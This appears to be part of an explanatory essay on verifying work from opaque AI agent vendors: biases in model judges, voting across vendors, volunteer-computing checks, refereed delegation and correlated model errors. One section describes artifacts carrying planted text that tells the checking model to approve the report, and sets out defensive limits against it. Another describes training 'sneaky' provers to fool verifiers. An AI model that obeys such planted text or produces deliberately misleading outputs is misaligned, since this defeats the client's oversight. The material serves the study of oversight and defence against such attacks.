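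Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (41% versus 51%).

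The judge should make different mistakes from the model that did the work, but a client of an opaque vendor doesn't know which model that was, so it can't tell whether the two are closely related. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent voters.

### Length and confidence

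*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much AI judges favor long answers. An AI judge compared a GPT-4 model's answers with the same model's standard answers. The model won 22.9% of the comparisons when asked for brief answers and 64.3% when asked for more detail. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 such biases, including preferences for length and an assertive tone. Even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that judges sometimes rewarded persuasive but logically unsound proofs.

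Human reviewers have the same weakness. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of academic papers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, which did little harm while good writing took effort. AI can now produce such prose on demand, so Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. A client can similarly give the checker only a figure, its unit and its source, without the confident paragraph around them.

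### When the judge is no better than the agent

A judge that could not have done the task itself may mark correct work as wrong. Suppose a judge grades an exam using its own answers as the key. If other models correctly answer every question that the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong, they lose a mark for each extra correct answer, and the best model comes last. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for questions with two possible answers in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

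A client can correct a biased judge with a few reliable labels. Suppose the judge passes 92% of a batch of 10,000 figures. An expert then checks 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds 85 correct, while the judge had passed 93 of the same 100. The judge was too generous by eight points on this sample, so the client lowers its estimate for the whole batch from 92% to 84%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses the judge's measured error rates. In the earlier notation, if the judge passes a share *p* of the work, the share that is wrong is

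*w* = (1 − *r* − *p*) / (1 − *r* − *a*).

When the judge does about as well as guessing, the denominator is close to zero, so the client needs many more labels to get a usable answer. The client also can't assume that rates measured on one vendor's work hold for another's, because a judge's bias depends on the model it is judging.

Dorner and colleagues found that a judge can cut the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They prove that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, *ρ*² is at most 1/2. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels, so a client that would have needed 200 still needs at least 100, however many verdicts it collects from the judge.

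The usual measure of a judge, its rate of agreement with experts, says little about this saving. Suppose 100 of 1,000 figures are wrong. Each judge in the table agrees with the truth on 900 of them:

| What the judge does | Agreement | Most that 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 100 |
| Flags 50 wrong figures and 50 correct ones | 90% | 125 |
| Flags all 100 wrong figures and 100 correct ones | 90% | 180 |

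The bound assumes that the client draws its labels at random, that each verdict is pass or fail, and that the client wants an estimate with no systematic error. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound to judges that give probabilities when the standard correction method is used. In their experiments, a pass-or-fail judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

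The limit depends on the assumption that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Opening a cited page is much easier than finding it, so a checker with tools may make far fewer mistakes than the agent. If the checker makes a tenth as many, the limit rises from two to 20. The limit also applies to estimating average quality, not to finding particular faults. With the last judge in the table, an expert would find all 100 wrong figures in only 200 checks, although the client couldn't be sure that none were missed without also sampling the figures the judge passed.

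### Text addressed to the checker

An artifact can contain text meant for the model that checks it, such as an instruction to approve the report or a claim that an auditor has already approved it. A remote agent can copy such text from a web page without anyone noticing, so its presence doesn't mean the vendor put it there. A checker that opens the cited sources may find more.

The checker should treat the artifact as data, which means taking instructions only from the client and examining any instructions in the artifact as part of its content. Telling the checker this helps but doesn't guarantee that it will comply, because a language model receives its instructions and the artifact as one stream of text. The client therefore needs limits outside the model. The checker should have no power to release payment and no access to passwords, and an ordinary program should accept nothing from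 it except a verdict in a fixed form. Where possible, ordinary code should also do the comparing, such as testing whether the number in the report equals the number in the source. If a report contains text meant to steer the checker, a person should review the report.

### Making work easier to judge

Some researchers train the model that does the work to produce answers that a weaker checker can judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems:

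1. They trained a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained a larger model, the *prover*, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did.
3. They retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful solutions were easier to check but somewhat less accurate than those produced by training for correctness alone.

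The method depends on knowing the right answers during training, because they separate the helpful role from the sneaky one. A vendor that trains its agent only to satisfy clients' checkers, without knowing which reports are right, rewards both helpful and sneaky behaviour.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

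Debate seems to help largely because the debaters know things the judge doesn't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when only the debaters had the text, but gave mixed results when the judge had the same information. Zhu and Cai add that long debates between agents can drift from the original problem. The heat-pump firm could have two of its own models argue over the report, but neither would know what the remote agent had read and left out.

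### Human reviewers miss faults too

People miss many errors too, though human review is often defended on the grounds that they catch what models miss. Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for a medical journal papers that each contained nine major planted errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, or 29%, and short training made little difference. That rate is close to the third of known defects that the best AI code reviewers found, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good criticism. When three developers labelled 60 AI code reviews for Pereira and colleagues, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

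Human attention is also limited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests its engineers completed. By April 2026 it had roughly succeeded. Total pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

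| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. These approvals roughly doubled, while the median reviewer continued to write about three reviews with comments a month.

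The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

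They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, instead of skipping it when the workload gets too heavy. The heat-pump firm could have a model check all 200 figures and have its analyst check only the ten key figures, whatever the model flags, and a small random sample of what it passes. Without that sample, the firm couldn't tell how much the model misses.

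## What is gained by giving the same job to several vendors?

In *redundant delegation*, the client gives the same job to several remote agents and compares their artifacts. A checker that reads only the market report can't notice an important source the report leaves out, but a second report on the same question may cite it. Differences between the reports can also show which figures most need checking.

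### The procedure

For the heat-pump report, the firm would do the following:

1. Send every vendor the same specification. If one agent asks whether "sales" means units or revenue, send the answer to all of them.
2. Keep the vendors from seeing each other's answers, since a copied report adds no evidence.
3. Bring the artifacts into a comparable form, such as a table of figures with their units, years and sources.
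4. Accept the entries on which the reports agree.
5. Escalate the rest, by opening the sources or ordering another report.

Suppose two vendors each get 10% of the 200 figures wrong, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer for a figure. Both will be right on about 162 figures and disagree on the other 38. An analyst can check those 38 against the sources in an hour and a quarter, instead of spending almost seven hours on all 200, and still find every error. Real vendors will do worse, because two that use the same model, subcontractor or bad source can make the same mistake.

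### What a majority is worth

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, which assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability *p* > 1/2, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

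With three vendors, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. At 90% accuracy, the chance of this is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%.

Five such vendors would reach 99.1%.

The reliability of a particular verdict depends on how the vendors voted. All three agree 73% of the time, and only one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. In the other 27% of cases they split two to one, and the majority is then right 90% of the time, no more often than a single vendor, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave only one. If an error would be serious, the client should investigate a split rather than accept the majority. If the client wants a majority verdict, it can order two reports first and a third only when they disagree. This always gives the same verdict as ordering three, but takes 2.18 reports on average.

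Several weak vendors may be less accurate than one good one. The majority answer from three vendors that are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time, slightly less often than one vendor at 90%. On questions where each vendor is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%. Even generally competent vendors can face such questions, for example when the evidence is misleading.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested voting among repeated attempts by the same model on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Eight attempts by a model with about 120 billion parameters solved 39.3 problems on average, while eight by a 20-billion-parameter model solved 31. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because a time limit left less time for each attempt.

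The larger model's best score was 42, but the competition's hosts estimated that at least one of 20 attempts by the model would be correct on about 45.5 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap to *selection loss*, which occurs when a correct answer is among the candidates but a more common wrong answer outvotes it. Some of the gap may come from allowing 20 attempts instead of eight. Still, a client that can easily check answers should do so rather than count votes. For example, if two reports say that no subsidy applies and the third links to a subsidy law, the firm should read the law to see whether it applies.

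A client that knows how often each vendor errs can also give the more reliable ones more weight, using methods developed for crowdsourcing.

### When do two artifacts agree?

Even numerical answers need a rule for what counts as agreement. One report may give sales of 41,203 and another "about 41,000", both from the same table. The client should set a tolerance before it sees the answers. Larger differences may also reveal a fault in the client's order, as when one vendor counts heat pumps and another counts complete heating systems.

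Two correct programs may have no lines in common, so the client has to compare their behaviour by differential testing, for example by running the same orders through both vendors' versions of the web shop.

For reports, the client can have a model extract the claims and match them across reports. The model should list separately any claim that appears in only one report, since that vendor may have invented it or the others may have missed it. Matching claims is less useful for the final recommendation, because two vendors can both advise entering the market for incompatible reasons.

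Once all the reports are in, the client can also ask each vendor to look for faults in the others' work. A vendor that has just researched the same market may notice gaps that an outside judge would miss. But it benefits from making its competitors look bad, so the client should count only complaints it can verify, such as one that links to a page contradicting a figure.

### How volunteer computing checked strangers' machines

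Scientists faced a similar problem when they began using the spare computing power of volunteers' home computers. Many of these projects use BOINC, an open-source system in development since 2002. Anderson (2019) reports in *BOINC* that about 700,000 devices were taking part in volunteer computing, and that projects had to treat them as anonymous and untrusted.

BOINC's standard check is to send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if their answers match. If they don't, BOINC sends the job to a third computer, and keeps sending it to more until enough results match (a *quorum*) or it reaches a limit. Correct results can differ slightly because computers round numbers differently, so each project can write a program that decides whether two results are equivalent. In some simulations, these small differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these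 simulations, BOINC sends all copies of a job to computers of the same type, which should produce identical results.

Doing every job twice at least halves the useful capacity. To avoid this, BOINC counts how many results in a row from each computer have passed the comparison. Once the count passes a threshold, BOINC duplicates that computer's jobs only occasionally, and less often as the count grows. This *adaptive replication* brings the total work down to little more than one run per job. BOINC keeps separate counts for different versions of a program, since a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its graphics chip.

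Agreement also proves little when almost every job has the same answer. In a search for prime numbers, a cheat could always report "not prime" and would usually match an honest computer. Anderson proposes requiring extra output that depends on the intermediate calculations. For the same reason, the heat-pump firm should ask each vendor to list the registers it searched and the search terms it used, along with an answer such as "no subsidy scheme applies".

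In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta compared ways to combine voting with spot checks. In the simulations, some volunteers were saboteurs who submitted bad results at a fixed rate. When a volunteer failed a spot check, the system blacklisted them and discarded all their earlier results.

Sarmenta's most efficient method calculates a *credibility* for each result, the probability that it is correct given the votes for it and the spot checks its producers have passed. The system keeps ordering further copies or making spot checks until the credibility reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose two vendors give the same yes-or-no answer, each has a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The answer's credibility is then

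0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 99.7%.

A client that requires 99% can stop there, while one that requires 99.9% needs more evidence.

The table shows what each method achieves when 20% of the volunteers are saboteurs. The result for spot checks comes from Sarmenta's formula, with each volunteer doing 50 jobs.

| Method | Wrong results accepted | Work compared with no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Voting alone | 1 in a million | More than 32 times |
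| Spot checks at a 10% rate, with blacklisting | At most about 1.8% | About 1.1 times |
| Credibility, with votes, spot checks and blacklisting | 1 in a million | About 3 times |

Blacklisting works only if saboteurs can't return under another name. If they leave after ten jobs and rejoin with a new identity, the limit for spot checks rises from 1.8% to about 20%, which is no better than not checking. A client that hires unknown vendors from public cards could have the same problem.

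### Finding the step where two providers disagree

For some computations, a client can get the correct answer without relying on a majority of its providers. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed that a method called *refereed delegation* lets a client with a weak computer do this if at least one provider is honest, meaning that it runs the agreed program correctly. The client doesn't need to know which provider is honest.

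Suppose two providers run the same 16-step program on the same input and return different answers. They began in the same state, meaning the same contents of memory, and ended in different ones, so at some step they must have diverged. The client finds it by asking each provider for a hash, or fingerprint, of its state at chosen points:

1. After step 8, the hashes match.
2. After step 12, they differ.
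3. After step 10, they match.
4. After step 11, they differ.

The dispute is therefore about step 11. The client takes the part of the agreed state that this step uses, performs the step itself and sees which provider got it wrong. Each question halves the range, so a billion steps need only about 30 questions. In *VerSum*, van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended the method to several servers that process large public logs. They stress that it works even if all the dishonest servers conspire.

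If every provider is dishonest, the method fails. When they all return the same wrong answer, there isn't even a dispute to investigate.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. When providers disagree about a training run, the client finds the first training step where they differ, then the first mathematical operation within that step where they differ. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

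All this requires honest providers to produce identical results, which ordinary graphics chips don't guarantee. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding can then change the answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which added about 60% to the running time of a one-billion-parameter model on one chip and 218% on an older one. With two providers, the total computation is less than ten times that of a single ordinary run, whereas they estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much. Their software supported only models that run on a single graphics chip.

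### How much agent work can be replayed?

Most agent work doesn't meet these conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an agent that searches the web may find a different page an hour later. A client could in principle specify the model, the random seed and saved copies of every page. But a client who orders a market report doesn't specify a program, and two honest vendors will use different models and search for different things. An opaque vendor would also have to commit to the intermediate steps it wants to keep private.

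Refereed delegation therefore suits parts of the job, such as a long calculation on fixed data. Even there, it shows only that the provider ran the calculation correctly, not that the data were right.

Narrowing a dispute is still useful for the rest of the report. If two vendors give different totals for the market, the firm can compare their regional figures, find the region where they differ and open the two sources for it. This doesn't guarantee the right answer, since both sources may be wrong, but it takes minutes and doesn't require either vendor to reveal its methods.

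### Paying vendors to check each other

A client can save money by letting one provider do the work and inviting others to challenge it. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes such systems for blockchains, public ledgers on which large computations are expensive to run. A result stands if nobody challenges it during the dispute period.

The weakness of this arrangement is the *verifier's dilemma*. As in the inspection game, checking a provider that is nearly always right is rarely worth the cost, so the checkers stop. Truebit, a system for outsourcing blockchain computations, deals with this by making the provider submit a deliberately wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, according to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019). Any checker that reports such an error wins a jackpot. If a check costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000 to make checking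 worthwhile. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes requiring several chosen providers to each submit an answer. A dispute starts if their answers differ, and outsiders can also challenge a result.

Paying each vendor whose answer matches the majority rewards guessing what the others will say. Suppose a vendor finds an obscure subsidy scheme and thinks that each of its competitors has only a 30% chance of finding it. It will probably earn more by reporting that no scheme exists, so the payment rule penalises the vendor that searched most thoroughly.

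In *peer prediction*, the client pays each vendor according to how well its answer predicts the others' answers. In the subsidy example, the client might treat "I found a scheme" as a forecast of a 30% chance that another vendor will report one, and "I found none" as a forecast of a 5% chance. A vendor that has found the scheme and expects the others to be honest will believe the 30% forecast, so it can expect to earn the most by telling the truth.

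But if all vendors always answer "none", the 5% forecast is nearly perfect every time, and they earn more than they would by working honestly. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that honesty typically isn't the stable outcome that pays most, and shows how to correct this for questions with two possible answers.

Another fix is to compare answers across many tasks. The client pays vendors for agreeing on a task, but subtracts the agreement expected from how often they give each answer on other tasks. Vendors that always say "none" then earn nothing. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, find that this helps but gives the client little control over borderline judgments. For example, if vendors have to rate suppliers as "good" or "poor", the payments often lead them to one particular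 standard for "good", whatever standard the client asked for.

These schemes are meant for questions whose answers the client can't verify. When the firm can check the answers against the subsidy law, it should do that and pay the vendor that was right, even if the others disagreed.

### What the extra vendors cost

If a report costs $100, using a second vendor costs another $100, and someone has to compare the two reports. This is easily worth doing if it saves an analyst five hours, but less so if the client can check the work quickly.

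Every vendor also receives the client's data. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, using three vendors raises the risk of a leak to almost 6%. Tomašev and colleagues point out that jobs needing a lot of sensitive background expose more private information, while self-contained jobs are easier to give to less trusted agents. The firm could give its sales plans to one vendor and ask the others only for public market figures.

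Redundancy also multiplies *side effects*, the changes an agent makes in the world beyond producing the artifact. If three agents each order a sample heat pump, the firm gets three pumps. Emails and financial trades are also hard to undo. For such jobs, the client can ask several vendors for plans or drafts, compare those, and let only one agent carry out the chosen version.

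## How often do models from different vendors make the same mistake?

If two vendors deliver the same wrong figure, comparing their reports won't reveal the error. The majority-vote calculations assumed that vendors err independently. Software engineers tested the same assumption on human programmers forty years ago.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two versions of the program for its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected when their outputs differed too much.

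For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities, each working alone, write the same program. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out faults that the versions had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

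Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers.

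Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a small class project with casual methods. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (about 1990), Knight and Leveson replied that their critics had published no statistical test of independence, and that a NASA-led study of 20 other programs, whose team included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion they had. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

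Knight and Leveson found that majority voting reduced failures. Their reply reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs under majority voting, which is about 18 times lower. Their published failure counts imply that the rate for three programs would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently.

### When two models are both wrong

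The peer-reviewed study *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would do so a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different providers and architectures.

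This measure uses only the questions both models got wrong, so two accurate models don't look alike merely because both are usually correct. However, Kim and colleagues note that it treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. Some may be nearly right, and better models may choose those more often, which could explain part of the agreement.

Kohli found in a preprint that nine AI judges from seven companies were worth about two independent votes. The judges decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

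Using judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, where 0 means no association and 1 means that two judges err on exactly the same items. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

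Suppose models from two vendors each get 10% of the heat-pump report's 200 figures wrong. Both would be wrong on about two figures if their errors were independent, but on about nine if the errors had a correlation of 0.39. If they gave the same wrong number in 60% of those nine cases, about five wrong figures would match, and an analyst who checked only the disagreements would miss them all. This is only an illustration, because the correlation and the 60% come from different tests, neither of which involved market research.

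### The effective number of votes

Kohli's figure of two votes comes from a formula that statisticians use for surveys. If *k* voters err independently, the variance of their average error is 1/*k* of a single voter's. If their errors have a mean correlation *r*, it is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of a single voter's. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters whose average would vary just as much:

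effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The mean correlation between judges in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Groups of five judges from the panel were equivalent to 1.96 on average. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Ambiguous sentence pairs might make the judges look more alike than they are, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Across four sets of tasks, the established methods that gave stable results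 closed at most 11% of the gap.

Most of these judges are 2024 and 2025 models that classified short texts or chose between two answers. The panel could be more or less useful for newer models writing long reports.

### The tasks that every model gets wrong

The preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures the *all-wrong rate*, the share of tasks on which every model in a pool is wrong. If this rate is *b*, a method that returns one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − *b* of the tasks. This limit applies to majority votes and to *routers*, programs that choose which model should handle each task. It doesn't apply to a client that combines correct parts of several reports or does some research of its own.

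Correlations between pairs of models don't determine the all-wrong rate. Consider two pools of three vendors, each doing four equally common tasks:

| Task | Vendors that are wrong in pool 1 | Vendors that are wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each vendor is wrong on half the tasks, and any two vendors are both wrong on a quarter of them. Independent errors would produce the same rates, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet all the vendors are wrong together on none of the tasks in pool 1 and on a quarter of them in pool 2.

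The example also shows that the majority can often be wrong even when the all-wrong rate is low. In pool 1, at least one vendor is right on every task, but the majority is wrong on three tasks out of four. In pool 2, the majority is wrong only on the first task. Pool 1 is better for a client that can easily check answers, while pool 2 is better for one that can only count votes.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models got 17 (5.2%) wrong. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and five mistakes in the answer key would bring the estimate below 4%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The gap between the predicted and observed rates grew as Chen added models, as would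 be expected if almost every model fails on the same small set of problems.

| Tasks | Models | All wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | up to about 3% |
| Science questions, free answers | Not all 52 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% |

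The last two rows use questions from the same science test. With answer options to choose from, at least one model in a large pool will probably pick the right one, even if only by luck. All the models are more likely to be wrong when they have to write their own answers. A panel of five models graded these free answers, so the 12.7% is less certain than the other rates. Still, a market report is a free answer, so a client ordering one can't rely much on a low all-wrong rate from a multiple-choice test.

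The all-wrong rate can't be higher than the error rate of the best model in the pool, so a pool with one of the more accurate models released since June would probably have a lower rate on the same mathematics problems. The rate could still be high on harder work.

### What a shared blind spot does to a vote

Suppose three vendors are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. On 5% of the questions, all three give the same wrong answer, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated web page. Each vendor is also wrong on another 5% of the questions, and these other errors are independent.

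On the remaining 95% of questions, each vendor is wrong with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. At least two of the three are wrong on about 0.8% of those questions, which is also about 0.8% of all questions after rounding. Together with the 5% of questions where they share an error, this makes the majority wrong on about 5.8% of questions.

| | All errors independent | 5% of questions with a shared error |
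|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| All three vendors agree | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |
| A two-to-one majority is wrong | 10.0% | 5.3% |

The vendors now agree more often, but a unanimous answer is about 43 times as likely to be wrong as before, and slightly more likely to be wrong than a two-to-one majority. A client that accepts unanimous answers and investigates only the splits would therefore leave the less reliable answers unchecked. Adding more vendors with the same blind spot could never raise accuracy above 95%.

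By the earlier formula, these three vendors count as about 1.5 votes. To see how unreliable their unanimous answers have become, the client also needs to know how often all three are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match.

### Where voting still helped

The preprint *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. It used the original specification and combined five agent systems with various models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of a million random inputs, 429 made two or more programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

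The most common fault was in a geometric test, where the specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and applied majority voting to each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with agents is useful.

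The averages somewhat overstate how much voting helped. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, which was over half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. 56% of the single programs also never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures. Voting protected well against one unusually bad program, but it did little when two of the three programs in a group shared the circle fault.

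In another preprint, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across more tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and discarded the solutions that failed three basic tests. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The gain was less than half what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Programs failed together even more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where a backup would be most useful.

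When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. But groups of five programs from one model had an average reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This is probably because good models produced more of the programs that passed the basic tests, and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The difference suggests that a client should consider how good its vendors are before considering how varied they are.

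Chen found the same problem with mixing good and bad models. Across 455 groups of three models, the majority answer was less accurate than the group's best model by an average of 2 percentage points on an easier set of questions and 10 on a harder one. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best model.

### Why vendors share mistakes

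Models from unconnected vendors can still make errors on the same tasks, because some tasks are hard for every model. Suppose half the figures in a report are easy and half are hard, and each vendor's model gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, or 10% overall. If the two models' errors are independent within each half, both models will be wrong on 1.64% of all the figures, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across the whole report.

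But difficulty explained little of the correlation in Kohli's test. Kohli measured how hard each pair of sentences was by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. On the main set, difficulty measured this way accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The true share could be larger, because the sentences that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

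Shared origins probably explain much of the remaining overlap in mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a preprint about software security, lists what two AI systems can have in common. Their developers may have trained them on the same public text and code. One model may descend from another, or both may have learned from the outputs of a third, a method called *distillation*. They may also use the same search engine or software tools. Ghanem notes that changing vendors usually leaves much of the training data the same.

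The client can also cause shared errors by writing an ambiguous request. If the heat-pump firm asks for "sales" without saying whether it means units or revenue, three vendors could all report units when the firm meant revenue. Ron and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the missile specification about how to measure an angle. Two ways of measuring it are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they gave different results in borderline cases under the specification's rounding rule.

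Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), a preprint, found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On one, all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The study traced this agreement to flaws in the test. Published correlations may therefore be somewhat too high, especially for the most accurate models, because flawed questions make up a larger share of their few "errors". For the same reason, a client should check the source before penalising three vendors that all contradict its own figure.

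### Getting a more independent answer

Nogueira and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for unconventional solutions, but the resulting programs still failed on largely the same inputs. Kohli found that rewording the question barely changed how similar the judges' errors were, but that telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar, leaving the nine judges equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes.

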